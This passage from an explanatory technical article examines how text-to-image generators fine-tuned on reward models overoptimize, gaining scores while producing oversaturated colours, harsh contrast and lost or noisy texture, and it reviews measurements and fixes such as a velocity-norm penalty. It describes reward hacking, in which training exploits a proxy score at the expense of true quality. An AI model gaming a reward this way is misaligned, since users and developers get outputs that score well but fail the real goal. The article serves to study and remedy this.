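# Visual artifacts of reward-overoptimized image generators

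## What happens when an image generator is trained to please a scoring model?

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Developers first train it on a very large collection of captioned images. Many then train it further to raise the score its pictures get from a second network, called a reward model. The reward model takes an image, usually with its prompt, and returns a number meant to predict how people would judge the image. This further training is called reward fine-tuning, and the generator before it is called the base model.

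Moderate training to please a scoring model often improves an image generator. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a generator this way in *ImageReward*, and human evaluators preferred it to the other training methods compared. If the training goes on too long, however, the score keeps rising while the pictures get worse. The defects fall into five groups: colours, contrast and sharpness that are too strong; surfaces that lose their texture or fill with noise; bodies and objects with the wrong shape; a drift away from the look of photographs; and neglect of the prompt, sometimes to the point where the generator returns nearly the same image every time.

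### From noise to picture

Researchers have studied these defects mostly in diffusion and flow models, which usually work in a compressed space. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) splits the job in two because most of the bits in a digital image describe detail that people hardly notice. An autoencoder handles that detail. Its encoder shrinks an image to a much smaller grid of numbers, the latent, and its decoder turns a latent back into pixels, so the generator only has to produce latents. In the design behind Stable Diffusion 3, described in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024), the encoder divides each side of the image by 8 and keeps 16 numbers per position. This reduces the roughly 3.1 million colour values of a 1024 by 1024 picture to 262,144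 numbers.

To train a diffusion model, developers add random noise of random strength to the latent of a real image and adjust the network until it predicts the noise well. Generation starts from pure noise. At each step, the network uses the prompt to estimate the noise in the current latent, and the sampler removes part of that estimate. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) used 50 such steps in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, which contains some of the earliest descriptions of reward-driven defects. The decoder then turns the final latent into pixels in a single pass.

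Flow models change the recipe a little. In the version that Esser and colleagues use, a straight line joins each latent $x_0$ to a sample of noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon$$

The network predicts the velocity, $\epsilon - x_0$, which gives the direction and speed along that line. Generation starts from pure noise at $t = 1$ and moves towards $t = 0$ by repeatedly subtracting a small multiple of the predicted velocity. The velocity norm, which measures the size of each update, is one of the quantities researchers track when they look for the origin of visual defects. Because each step starts from the previous result, a small bias in the velocity can add up to a large change in the finished picture.

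Autoregressive generators produce an image piece by piece instead of gradually removing noise. *Janus-Pro* (2025) describes a typical case, in which a tokenizer represents an image as a sequence of discrete codes and a transformer produces the codes one at a time, much as a language model produces words.

### How human choices become a score

People find it much easier to say which of two pictures they like better than to give a picture a numerical score, so most preference reward models start from comparisons. For ImageReward, Xu and colleagues had annotators rank between four and nine images for the same prompt, then broke each ranking into pairs, which gave them 136,892 pairs from 8,878 prompts.

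The Bradley-Terry formula, a standard model of paired comparisons, connects the pairs to a score. If the network gives two images the scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, the predicted probability that people prefer image 1 is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

When two images have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. When the scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring image has about a 73% chance. Training the scoring model raises the probability that the formula assigns to people's actual choices, which pushes the scores of chosen images up and those of rejected images down.

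The formula depends only on the gap between two scores, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing. It also sets no upper limit on scores. It doesn't determine the score of an image unlike any that annotators compared, but the network will still return a number for it.

Several scores in use are built on CLIP without comparison data. CLIP is a network trained on 400 million captioned images from the web to place a picture and its matching caption close together as vectors. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) measures the similarity of the two vectors, sets negative values to zero and multiplies by 2.5. It was designed to grade captions and uses no preference data. The LAION aesthetic predictor, which Schuhmann (2022) released with *LAION-Aesthetics*, is a linear formula on top of CLIP's image vector, fitted to ratings from 1 to 10. It does not take the prompt as input,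 so it cannot measure whether a picture shows what the user asked for.

The preference models differ mainly in their underlying network and in whose choices they were trained on. ImageReward builds on BLIP, another network that links images and text, and was trained on the rankings described above. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) introduced PickScore, a version of CLIP trained further on 583,747 examples from a public web application where users wrote their own prompts and picked between two results. *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) introduced HPSv2, which is also based on CLIP but was trained on a dataset of 798,090 choices by hired annotators. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) replaced CLIP with Qwen2-VL, a much larger vision-language model, and used 1.17 million comparisons, some of them against high-quality real photographs. HPSv3 predicts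 a mean score and a spread for each image and averages the preference formula over the resulting range of scores, so that doubtful labels count for less.

Different scoring models' numbers are not interchangeable. HPSv2 produces raw values such as 0.33, while HPSv3 gives one strong generator an average of 10.55. HPSv2 also divides its raw values by a learned temperature before applying the formula, so the 73% rule does not hold for gaps between those values.

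Object detectors can also serve as rewards. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) uses Grounding DINO, a network that locates named objects, to check whether a picture contains the things in its prompt. Vision-language models can judge more kinds of request. In *Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026), one model breaks each prompt into yes-or-no questions, another answers them from the picture, and the share of "yes" answers is the reward.

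PickScore correctly predicted held-out choices by its own web users 70.5% of the time, against 68.0% for human experts on the same pairs and 56.8% for random guessing. Wu and colleagues report 83.3% for HPSv2 on their own test set but 65.7% on ImageReward's, where one person agreed with another only 65.3% of the time. So a reward model predicts a stranger's choice about as well as another person does, at least on pictures from ordinary generators. Ma and colleagues point out that most earlier preference models were trained on the output of Stable Diffusion and its variants, and that nobody had validated them well outside that range. Reward fine-tuning moves a generator towards whatever scores highest, and nothing keeps its output similar to the pictures that annotators saw.

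### Four ways to train on a score

The most direct method backpropagates the reward model's score through the generator and adjusts every weight in the direction that raises the score. ReFL, from Xu and colleagues, does this from a randomly chosen late step of the denoising process. DRaFT, from Clark and colleagues, starts from the finished image and backpropagates through either all the sampling steps or only the last few. Using just the last step used computing time most efficiently.

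Policy-gradient methods need only the score itself. DDPO treats denoising as a chain of decisions and makes the decisions that led to high-scoring pictures more likely. GRPO methods generate a group of pictures for each prompt and reward each picture according to how its score compares with the rest of the group. Reward-weighted regression methods, which include DiffusionNFT and AWM, generate pictures and then train the generator on them in nearly the ordinary way, giving more weight to those with high scores. DPO uses no score during training and adjusts the generator directly on pairs of a preferred and a rejected picture.

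Policy gradients are the natural choice when the scoring model is a detector or a vision-language judge, since these often supply no usable gradient. When a gradient is available, using it directly is far more efficient. Clark and colleagues maximised the LAION aesthetic score more than 200 times faster this way than DDPO did. The speed helps as long as a higher score means a better picture, but beyond that point it makes the images deteriorate sooner.

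Under GRPO, differences in score that no viewer would notice can keep steering the generator, because the training signal does not fade as the pictures become equally good. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each picture's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. If four pictures score 0.30, 0.31, 0.32 and 0.33, the average is 0.315, the standard deviation is about 0.011, and the best picture receives a signal of about +1.34. If the gaps between the scores were a tenth as large, the best picture would still receive about +1.34, ignoring the tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

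### Overoptimization, and what to compare with

The proxy reward is the score that training raises. The gold reward is the quality that score stands for, which only people or a measure independent of the training can assess. Overoptimization is training past the point where the gold reward starts to fall while the proxy reward keeps rising. Many papers call this reward hacking, which Hong and colleagues define similarly as optimizing an imperfect proxy at the expense of the true objective.

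The Bradley-Terry formula provides a rough test. If fine-tuning raises a preference score by 5 on the formula's scale, people should choose the new pictures over the old ones more than 99% of the time. If they do not, the score has risen for reasons that have little to do with preference.

Ban and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on HPSv3 alone for 1,000 steps and tracked other measures on 1,000 held-out prompts. The HPSv3 score rose by 33%, while faithfulness to the prompt, measured with their checklist of questions, fell by about 14%. The 33% figure deserves little weight because a preference score has no natural zero, so shifting the scale would change the percentage. The 14% drop is easier to interpret, though it also comes from an automated judge, which matched a human annotator on 91.9% of 1,810 questions. The experiment shows that the two measures moved in opposite directions,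 but not that people liked the new images less overall, since a viewer might accept a missed detail in exchange for a more attractive image.

A falling measure also doesn't prove that reward training caused every fault in the picture. In 2023 Xu and colleagues already listed wrong object counts, missing attributes, and distorted or duplicated limbs among the well-known problems of text-to-image models, and they offered reward training as a remedy. A photorealistic portrait with a six-fingered hand is therefore not evidence of overoptimization until someone has checked what the base model draws for the same prompt. A fair comparison also uses the same starting noise, so that the two pictures differ only because of the training, and covers enough prompts to compare error rates. Here, an artifact means a defect that reward training introduced or made more common.

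A reward-trained image generator can produce visible artifacts and still score higher than its base model, so artifacts alone don't show that training did harm. Hong and colleagues trained the 1-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro on several rewards and found doubled limbs and bent tennis rackets under all of them. Yet every reward-trained version scored higher than the base model's overall 0.278 on WISE, a benchmark that rates consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetics. Training on HPS, a human preference score, raised the overall score to 0.359 and realism from 0.355 to 0.452.

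Most generators use classifier-free guidance, which runs the network with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. Kirstain and colleagues found that users usually preferred pictures made at a guidance scale of 9 to pictures made at 3. If the base and fine-tuned models are sampled at different scales, the resulting difference could therefore be mistaken for an effect of the reward.

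Earlier selection for taste has also shaped the base model. Schuhmann reports that the developers of Stable Diffusion V1 trained it on images that the LAION predictor had scored at 5 or more, and the same predictor later became a popular reward for fine-tuning that model. Esser and colleagues filtered their training data by predicted aesthetics, then applied DPO to the finished high-resolution model. Comparing a fine-tuned model with such a base model will therefore miss any part of a defect that earlier rounds of training introduced.

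## Why do colours, contrast and sharpness become too strong?

Pictures from an overtrained generator often look like over-edited photographs. Grass turns an almost fluorescent green. Shadows become solid black (crushed shadows) and clouds or sunlit walls become plain white (blown highlights), losing any detail they held. Edges harden, and many gain a thin bright or dark outline, the halo that heavy sharpening leaves in a photograph. The white balance, which keeps white objects looking white under any light, can also drift and leave an unnatural tint over the whole scene.

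*NormGuard* (Pan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) measured the overly strong colours, contrast and sharpness, while many descriptions of them are based on a handful of sample pictures. It also found that the generator takes longer steps from noise to picture after reward training, which could cause these effects.

### Measuring contrast and colour

Pan and colleagues start from the red, green and blue values of each pixel, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and convert them into one luminance channel and two chroma channels:

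$$Y = 0.2126R + 0.7152G + 0.0722B, \qquad C_b = \frac{B-Y}{1.8556}, \qquad C_r = \frac{R-Y}{1.5748}$$

Luminance, $Y$, approximates how bright the pixel looks. The chroma values give the pixel's departure from grey along a blue axis and a red axis, and both are zero when $R$, $G$ and $B$ are equal. The two statistics are the variances of these channels over the $H \times W$ pixels of a picture:

$$E_{\text{lum}} = \text{Var}[Y] = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{x,y}\left(Y(x,y)-\bar{Y}\right)^2, \qquad E_{\text{chroma}} = \text{Var}[C_b] + \text{Var}[C_r]$$

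A picture with half its pixels at luminance 0.4 and half at 0.6 has a luminance variance of 0.01. If half the pixels are black and half white, the variance is 0.25, the highest possible value. Pan and colleagues compute both statistics for each picture and average them over the test set.

Variance doesn't depend on the mean, so these measures miss any shift that is the same across the whole image. A sheet of uniform, vivid red has a chroma variance of zero. Adding the same tint to every pixel changes neither measure, which makes them a poor test of white balance. Luminance variance also combines variation at every scale, from the difference between sky and ground to the halo around a twig, so a rise in it shows stronger variation between light and dark but not necessarily harder edges. The evidence on sharpness comes from people and AI judges looking at the pictures.

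### Longer steps from noise to picture

Pan and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a flow model, to raise its PickScore. They used three training methods: DiffusionNFT, AWM, and an online form of DPO in which the generator makes several pictures for each prompt and trains on the best-scoring and worst-scoring ones as a pair. All three methods raised the model's velocity norm by between 5% and 15% compared with the base model, and the increase was even across the generation steps.

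A short calculation connects longer velocities to stronger pictures. If $D$ is the sum of all the steps that the sampler subtracts from its starting noise $\epsilon$, the finished latent is

$$x_0 = \epsilon - D$$

Suppose training multiplies every velocity by $1+d$ and leaves its direction alone. The sum becomes $(1+d)D$, and since $D = \epsilon - x_0$, the sampler now ends at

$$x_0' = \epsilon - (1+d)(\epsilon - x_0) = (1+d)\,x_0 - d\,\epsilon$$

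This is the old latent, enlarged, minus a faint copy of the starting noise. The energy of a latent is the sum of its squared values. If picture and noise are uncorrelated, the cross term averages out and the expected energy is

$$\mathbb{E}\|x_0'\|^2 = (1+d)^2\,\mathbb{E}\|x_0\|^2 + d^2\,\mathbb{E}\|\epsilon\|^2$$

For small $d$, the first factor is about $1+2d$ and the second term is tiny, so increasing the velocity norm by a fraction $d$ raises the energy by a fraction of about $2d$. If $d = 0.10$ and the picture and noise each have an energy of 1, the new energy is $1.21 + 0.01 = 1.22$, close to the approximation of 1.20. The observed norm increases of 5% to 15% correspond to energies between about 1.11 and 1.35.

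The decoder turns a latent with more energy into a picture whose pixels lie further from their average. Pan and colleagues checked this in two settings and found luminance variance 24% and 46% higher than the base model's. Standard deviation, the typical distance of a pixel from the picture's average luminance, is the square root of variance, so it rose by about 11% and 21%.

A 21% stretch is easy to see. In a picture with an average luminance of 0.5, it pushes pixels above about 0.91 past 1, the brightest possible value, and pixels below about 0.09 to below 0. Those pixels become pure white or pure black, and the detail that separated them disappears.

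The evidence on colour is less direct. Chroma variance also moved away from the base model's value, but Pan and colleagues call this a shift rather than a rise, and their examples show that pictures with low chroma variance look washed out.

The energy calculation explains why longer steps should strengthen contrast, but it is too rough to predict by how much. It treats the velocities as fixed in advance, whereas a real sampler feeds each new latent back into the network, so a longer first step changes every later prediction. It also assumes that picture and noise are uncorrelated, although a deterministic sampler computes the whole picture from the noise. With a correlation of 0.2, the energy in the example would be about 1.18 instead of 1.22. Nor does the decoder convert latent energy into luminance variance at a fixed rate. A velocity norm 15% above the base model's gives about 35% more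 latent energy, but Pan and colleagues measured a 46% rise in luminance variance in one setting.

### The same look from strong guidance

Classifier-free guidance produces a very similar look when the guidance scale is too high. Written for velocities predicted with the prompt ($v_{\text{cond}}$) and without it ($v_{\text{uncond}}$), guidance is

$$v_{\text{cfg}} = v_{\text{uncond}} + \omega\,(v_{\text{cond}} - v_{\text{uncond}})$$

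When the scale $\omega$ is above 1, guidance overshoots the prediction made with the prompt. Suppose a velocity had only two components, and the prediction was $(10, 0)$ with the prompt and $(9, -1)$ without it. At a scale of 5, guidance gives $(14, 4)$, which has a length of 14.6 instead of 10.

The extra length enters in a single arithmetic step, so the sampler can remove it. *Common Diffusion Noise Schedules and Sample Steps are Flawed* (2023) traced overexposed pictures to the large scale of the guided output, and proposed multiplying that output by a ratio of standard deviations to restore the scale of the prediction made with the prompt. A similar fix for flow models shortens the guided velocity to the length of $v_{\text{cond}}$ without changing its direction. In the example, $(14, 4)$ becomes $(9.6, 2.7)$. Pan and colleagues say this method, which they take from the video generator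 STIV, removes the artifacts of guidance.

*Eliminating Oversaturation and Artifacts of High Guidance Scales in Diffusion Models* (2024) splits the difference between the predictions made with and without the prompt into two parts, one parallel to the prediction made with the prompt and one perpendicular to it. For example, if the prediction made with the prompt points along the first axis and the difference is $(1, 1)$, the parallel part, $(1, 0)$, only makes the prediction longer, while the perpendicular part, $(0, 1)$, changes its direction. The paper's experiments linked oversaturation mainly to the parallel part and better image quality to the perpendicular part, so the proposed sampler gives the parallel part less weight.

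*Representation Conditioning for Generation* (2026) reports the same pattern for autoguidance, which uses a prediction from a weaker version of the model instead of the prediction without the prompt. The parallel part made up 50% to 60% of the update's length. Samples became oversaturated above a scale of about 2, and removing the parallel part allowed scales of 2.5 to 3.

Longer latents also go with stronger colours in the model family that Pan and colleagues studied. In *Angle Domain Guidance*, Jin, Xiao and colleagues (2025) raised the guidance weight in Stable Diffusion 3.5 on prompts from COCO, a dataset of captioned photographs. The latents grew longer and the decoded pictures more saturated. The paper also proves, for a simplified case where each class of image forms a round cluster, that guidance pushes a class on the outer edge further outward than ordinary sampling does. Its sampler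 rotates the prediction towards the prompt and limits its length to about 1.4 times that of the prediction made with the prompt.

Excess length may not be the whole explanation even for guidance. *Rethinking Oversaturation in Classifier-Free Guidance via Low Frequency* (Song and Lai, 2025) attributes oversaturation to redundant low-frequency signals, the broad areas of light and colour, which build up from step to step. Song and Lai locate the redundancy by how fast these signals change between steps. Reducing its weight also lessened oversaturation in several versions of Stable Diffusion. Both explanations can be true, since extra length in the latent may well consist largely of broad areas of colour.

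### Why the repair fails after reward training

Pan and colleagues tried the guidance repair on their reward-trained models. At every step they kept the direction of the fine-tuned velocity and shortened it to the base model's length:

$$v_\theta' = \frac{\|v_{\text{ref}}\|}{\|v_\theta\|}\; v_\theta$$

Here $v_\theta$ is the fine-tuned model's velocity and $v_{\text{ref}}$ the base model's. The pictures still had over-sharpened edges and unnatural lighting, and the rescaling added new artifacts. It did not help the scores either. Across four models trained on PickScore, the score changed by between −0.004 and +0.001. In one of the two models trained on HPSv2, it fell from 0.308 to 0.300. The base model scored 0.289, so the rescaling removed about two fifths of the gain from training.

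They argue that reward training builds the longer steps into the network's weights. Guidance combines two of the network's outputs without changing the weights, so the sampler can undo the combination. The fine-tuned network, however, adapts its predictions to the latents that its own longer steps produce. If the sampler shortens the steps, the network receives latents that were rare in its training.

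The repair may also have failed because part of the defect lies in the direction of the velocity. The experiment does not rule this out. Two velocities with the same norm can lead to a flat picture and a harsh one, and rescaling changes only the norm, so it keeps any contrast that comes from the direction.

An experiment by Beltran-Velez, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along*, gives some support to the role of direction. They trained generators on ImageReward and then sampled with the velocity

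$$v_{\text{base}} + w\,(v_{\text{RL}} - v_{\text{base}})$$

where $v_{\text{RL}}$ comes from the trained model. Setting $w$ above 1 pushes the generator further along the change that training had already made. This generally gave the highest scores of all and the worst pictures, which turned very bright and white when $w$ was large enough. So the change that training made to the velocity already pointed towards brighter pictures, and the scoring model kept paying for more of it.

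Pan and colleagues also asked whether longer velocities earn a higher score. For 6,400 samples from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium they computed

$$S(t) = v_\theta(x_t, t)^{\top} a(t)$$

where $a(t)$ is the gradient of the final score with respect to the latent at time $t$. The product gives the effect on the score of stretching the velocity very slightly at that moment. Its sign differed from picture to picture, and the average stayed close to zero. The spread across samples was between 3 and 100 times the size of the average. From this they concluded that shortening the velocities during training was unlikely to cost much reward.

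The result applies only to an average over prompts and a very small stretch. Length can still affect the score of an individual picture, since stretching raises some scores and lowers others. A stretch of 10% may behave differently, because the effect of a large change need not follow the slope at zero. The average is also not exactly zero everywhere. With 6,400 independent samples, its standard error is one eightieth of the spread, so at a time when the average is a third of the spread, it lies about 27 standard errors from zero. Such a weak pull could add up over many updates.

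### Where the extra length might come from

Pan and colleagues leave open why the velocities become longer. The near-zero average they report makes this more puzzling, because a score that doesn't consistently favour longer steps should not lengthen them under three different training methods.

Geometry may explain a small part of the increase in the velocity's norm, because adding a perpendicular change to a vector always makes it longer, by Pythagoras' theorem. If training changed the velocity by a perpendicular amount one third of its length, the norm would rise by about 5% even if nothing favoured a longer vector. A 15% rise would require a perpendicular change more than half as long as the velocity, so this effect seems unlikely to be the main cause.

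Pushing the model away from bad pictures may also make colours, contrast and sharpness too strong. DPO lowers its loss partly by moving the model's velocity on rejected pictures away from the base model's, while DiffusionNFT and AWM use different formulas to steer the velocity away from low-scoring samples. Like guidance, all three extrapolate away from something unwanted. *Diffusion-SDPO* (2025) attributes the saturated and distorted pictures of ordinary DPO training to gradients from the rejected image, which gradually damage the model's behaviour on the preferred one. Limiting the influence of those gradients helped pictures keep their structure and style for longer during training. This result is consistent with extrapolation causing the artifacts, but it doesn't show that the push increases the velocity's magnitude.

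### Limiting the length during training

Since rescaling failed at generation time, Pan and colleagues added a penalty to the training itself:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{norm}} = \lambda \cdot \max\left\{0,\; \frac{\|v_\theta\|^2 - \|v_{\text{ref}}\|^2}{\|v_{\text{ref}}\|^2}\right\}$$

The penalty is zero unless the fine-tuned velocity is longer than the base model's. If it is 10% longer, the penalty is $0.21\lambda$. Training can still turn the velocity in any direction that raises the score, whereas the usual penalty on the squared distance between the two velocities penalizes changes in direction as well as length.

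They tested the penalty in seven combinations of reward model, generator and training method. Two vision-language models, Qwen3.5 and GPT-4.1, compared pictures from each penalised model with pictures from a model trained the same way without the penalty. The forensic realism score came from a detector called Forensic-Chat, where a higher score means the picture more closely resembles a real photograph.

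| Reward model | Generator | Method | Qwen3.5: penalty / plain | GPT-4.1: penalty / plain | Realism: plain → penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | SD3.5 Medium | DiffusionNFT | 64% / 35% | 67% / 30% | 0.248 → 0.310 |
| PickScore | SD3.5 Medium | DPO | 68% / 28% | 47% / 20% | 0.468 → 0.472 |
| PickScore | SD3.5 Medium | AWM | 72% / 28% | 73% / 23% | 0.283 → 0.269 |
| PickScore | FLUX.2 4B | DiffusionNFT | 47% / 38% | 51% / 46% | 0.239 → 0.274 |
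| PickScore | FLUX.2 4B | AWM | 59% / 41% | 55% / 38% | 0.277 → 0.320 |
| HPSv2 | SD3.5 Medium | DiffusionNFT | 58% / 42% | 52% / 47% | 0.218 → 0.299 |
| HPSv2 | FLUX.2 4B | DiffusionNFT | 63% / 36% | 60% / 36% | 0.240 → 0.274 |

Both vision-language judges preferred the penalised model in all seven cases, and the remaining comparisons were ties. Realism, as measured by a forensic detector, fell in one case, Stable Diffusion 3.5 trained with AWM on PickScore, where both judges also favoured the penalty most strongly. The penalty had little effect on reward, changing PickScore by between −0.003 and +0.011 and HPSv2 by between −0.004 and +0.001. It also brought the luminance and chroma variances closer to the base model's values, which is the best evidence that the longer velocities cause at least part of the excess contrast.

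The win rates need careful interpretation. The judges were told to look for faults including excessive sharpening, clipped highlights and artificial colour casts, which are the defects the penalty targets. No people rated the pictures. Every comparison was against a model with plain reward training, so a high win rate does not show that the penalised pictures match the base model's. Some margins are also narrow. Each rate comes from three random seeds and 300 samples, and even if that means 900 comparisons, a split of 52% to 47% could easily be chance.

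Adding the length penalty to the usual distance penalty also raised realism. On FLUX.2, with a distance penalty weight of 0.001, realism rose from 0.256 to 0.329, while PickScore fell from 0.903 to 0.899. With a weight of 0.0001, realism rose only from 0.270 to 0.278.

Pan and colleagues expected longer velocities to do more harm when the sampler takes fewer, larger steps, since each step then overshoots further. They tested this on FLUX.2 by cutting the number of steps from 28 to 10 and then to 4. The penalised model's lead in win rate went from 9 percentage points to 22 and then 20. This is one jump followed by a plateau, not the steady growth they describe, and part of the jump comes from ties, which made up 15% of comparisons at 28 steps and none at the lower counts. The realism scores do not show a growing advantage either, as they fell by 0.050 for the plain model and 0.053 for the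 penalised one between 28 steps and 4. The penalty helped at every step count, but the evidence that it helps more with fewer steps is weak.

### Strong colour under other training methods

The *NormGuard* analysis leaves out Flow-GRPO, one of the policy-gradient methods. Flow-GRPO's training signal passes through the probability of each random generation step, so it doesn't pull individual velocities towards a target as the other three methods do. But policy-gradient training can produce the same look. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes severe oversaturation in pictures from a FLUX generator trained with GRPO on HPSv2, while the HPSv2 score kept rising. The oversaturation was judged by eye, and the velocity wasn't measured.

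Longer velocities cannot explain oversaturation in autoregressive generators, which have no velocity to lengthen. Hong and colleagues found that pictures from one such generator, Janus-Pro, looked saturated and unrealistic after training on HPS, and that adding an object detector as a second reward did not fix this. The simplest explanation is that HPS gives vivid pictures higher scores, so training makes the pictures more vivid.

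Optimizing for a reward can also distort images without any change to the generator's weights. *MIRA* (2025) includes a test that pairs a prompt for a black animal with an artificial reward that measures only brightness. The comparison method, DNO, searches for starting noise that leads to a higher score. After 50 rounds, it produced an image that was far too white and no longer realistic.

The scoring models' preferences alone do not explain the *NormGuard* results, though. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026), a study of models that fill in missing parts of pictures, found that HPSv2 tends to give higher scores to bright, vivid images, while PickScore tends to favour dim lighting and muted colours. If that also holds for whole pictures, the excess contrast that Pan and colleagues saw after PickScore training is the opposite of what PickScore favours, and a side effect of the training method,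 such as longer velocities, is a more plausible explanation.

The most careful measurements from outside the *NormGuard* experiments come from Beltran-Velez and colleagues. They trained four generators that draw objects from the ImageNet categories, using ImageReward at three strengths: 1, 10 and 40. The strength sets the weight of the score against a penalty for leaving the base model. For each trained model they made 3,000 pictures from the same set of starting noises and measured five properties:

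- brightness, the average luminance;
- contrast, the standard deviation of luminance;
- saturation, the average over pixels of the gap between the largest and smallest colour value, divided by the largest;
- colourfulness, which combines the average and the spread of the red-green and yellow-blue differences;
- whiteness, the average over pixels of the smallest of the three colour values.

They computed the same figures for 3,000 real ImageNet photographs as a reference. A uniform shift of the whole picture changes its brightness and whiteness, but not its luminance variance or chroma variance.

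Stronger training repaired some malformed objects, especially in two of the generators, JiT and REPA, but made the pictures noticeably brighter and whiter. This is a different fault from fluorescent colour, because pure white has zero saturation and a picture that drifts towards it loses colour. JiT works directly on pixels, with no latent or decoder, so the drift towards white can arise without the latent-energy mechanism that Pan and colleagues describe.

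Beltran-Velez and colleagues reduced the drift by training each generator in two stages, first with a reward based on how well a classifier could tell its pictures from real ones, then with ImageReward. At a similar amount of drift, generators trained in both stages scored higher on HPSv2 than those trained on ImageReward alone. Their explanation is that training on a preference score normally has to correct the base model's errors and match people's taste at the same time, and the strong training needed for the corrections also exaggerates the taste.

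Reference photographs matter because the point at which attractive colour becomes excessive is partly a matter of opinion. *Meta Flow Maps enable scalable reward alignment* (2026) describes ImageNet samples as higher in quality and "more colourful" after fine-tuning on HPSv2, and presents this as an improvement. HPSv2, ImageReward and PickScore scores all rose during that training, but this is weak support because the three preference models may favour the same look. Comparing the samples with photographs at least shows whether the added colour makes them more or less realistic.

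## Why do some images lose fine texture while others fill with noise?

Reward training can strip fine detail from some images and add too much to others. In the smooth images, skin loses its pores and cloth loses its weave, but the broad shading and bright highlights stay, so a face looks like wax or polished plastic. In the others, fur, armour and buildings gain far more detail than the scene needs, and high-frequency noise covers the surfaces.

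Some reward models give lower scores to pictures that contain more than the prompt mentions, which pushes a generator towards plain images. But patterns a few pixels wide can raise a score without improving the picture, and strong training amplifies them until they are visible. The same generator could show both defects at once, with too little texture on a cheek and too much grain in the background.

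### Measuring fine detail

One way to measure fine detail is to blur a copy of the luminance channel, subtract it from the original and take the variance of what remains:

$$E_{\text{fine}} = \text{Var}\left[\,Y - \text{blur}(Y)\,\right]$$

A waxy surface lowers this number and noise raises it. JPEG file size changes similarly, because JPEG stores smooth areas in very few bytes. Neither measure separates skin pores from random speckle of the same strength, so a higher value may mean better texture or worse noise. Telling which requires human judgment or comparison with real photographs.

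### Lower scores for richer pictures

In *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied how reward models score pictures that go beyond a literal reading of the prompt. They used a language model to elaborate on 360,000 prompts from the Pick-a-Pic data, and generated a new picture from each rewritten prompt with recent image generators. They grouped each new picture, called the refined one, with two older pictures, one that a web user had chosen and one the user had rejected. They counted how often each reward model scored the supposedly better picture higher.

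| Scoring model | Chosen above rejected | Refined above chosen |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP, contrastive score | 63.3% | 48.4% |
| CLIP | 64.3% | 52.8% |
| ImageReward | 64.6% | 58.0% |
| HPSv2 | 67.0% | 71.6% |
| PickScore | 74.8% | 75.4% |
| Aesthetic predictor (no prompt) | 50.9% | 77.8% |

CLIP and BLIP scored the refined picture higher little more than half the time, and ImageReward did only slightly better. HPSv2 and PickScore scored it higher about three-quarters of the time. The paper's claim that preference models built on CLIP and BLIP score detailed pictures too low therefore fits ImageReward much better than HPSv2 or PickScore.

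Ba and colleagues also built their dataset so that the refined picture always ranked first. That picture usually came from a newer generator and a longer prompt, so a model could recognize it by the generator's general look. Their reward model, trained on such triplets, ranked the refined picture first 100% of the time, which suggests the difference was easy to spot.

In a second comparison, Ba and colleagues used the same generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, for both the short and the refined prompts. With the refined prompts, CLIP's average score fell from 0.340 to 0.326 and ImageReward's from 0.955 to 0.914. HPSv2's average fell only from 0.277 to 0.276, and PickScore's from 22.034 to 22.012. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, PickScore's gap of 0.022 predicts that people would choose the picture from the short prompt 50.5% of the time, barely more than chance. The average from the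 aesthetic predictor, which does not read the prompt, rose from 6.555 to 6.780.

Their explanation starts from the information in a picture, $I(v)$, which they split into the part that the prompt $t$ accounts for and everything else:

$$I(v) = I(v;t) + I(v|t), \qquad \text{CLIP}(v,t) \approx \frac{I(v;t)}{\sqrt{I(t)\,I(v)}}$$

Suppose the prompt carries 10 units of information and the picture shows all of it, plus 30 units of lighting, scenery and texture. The score is $10/\sqrt{10 \times 40} = 0.50$. If those extras grow to 60 units, the score drops to $10/\sqrt{10 \times 70} \approx 0.38$, although the picture still shows everything the user asked for. The formula is only an analogy for cosine similarity, but it fits the direction of the averages, where CLIP's score fell and the score from the predictor that ignores the prompt rose.

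The refined prompts added objects, backgrounds and atmosphere along with finer surfaces, and the study does not separate them. A reward that penalizes the extra content may therefore not penalize fine texture such as skin pores. A generator could respond to it by leaving out furniture but still rendering wood grain.

The training experiments are only weak evidence of smoothing. Ba and colleagues fine-tuned the Turbo model with DRaFT. Training on HPSv2 changed the tone and added little detail, ImageReward changed almost nothing, and PickScore added detail but distorted style and colour. None of these reported changes is smoothing. Training on CLIP did lower a JPEG-based measure of visual information from 313 to 280, but that run collapsed, with its score on GenEval, a test of whether pictures contain the requested objects, falling from 0.69 to 0.13. The JPEG comparison omits the models trained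 on the other three rewards.

The same comparison shows how much smoothness can vary before any reward training. FLUX.1-dev scored 271 on the JPEG measure and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large scored 375, though FLUX.1-dev had the higher aesthetic score. A plain or glossy picture from a fine-tuned FLUX model may get much of its look from the base model.

Ba and colleagues then tried removing the penalty. They trained one reward model on targets that ignore differences in CLIP score above a threshold, so extra detail cannot lower the result, and had another judge the picture without the prompt. Training with the prompt-free model raised the JPEG measure from 313 to 335. In a study with 300 prompts, ten annotators preferred the resulting pictures to the base model's 70.9% of the time and to those of a PickScore-trained model 61.7% of the time, but the study doesn't show how much of that preference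 came from texture.

### Texture that a small input removes

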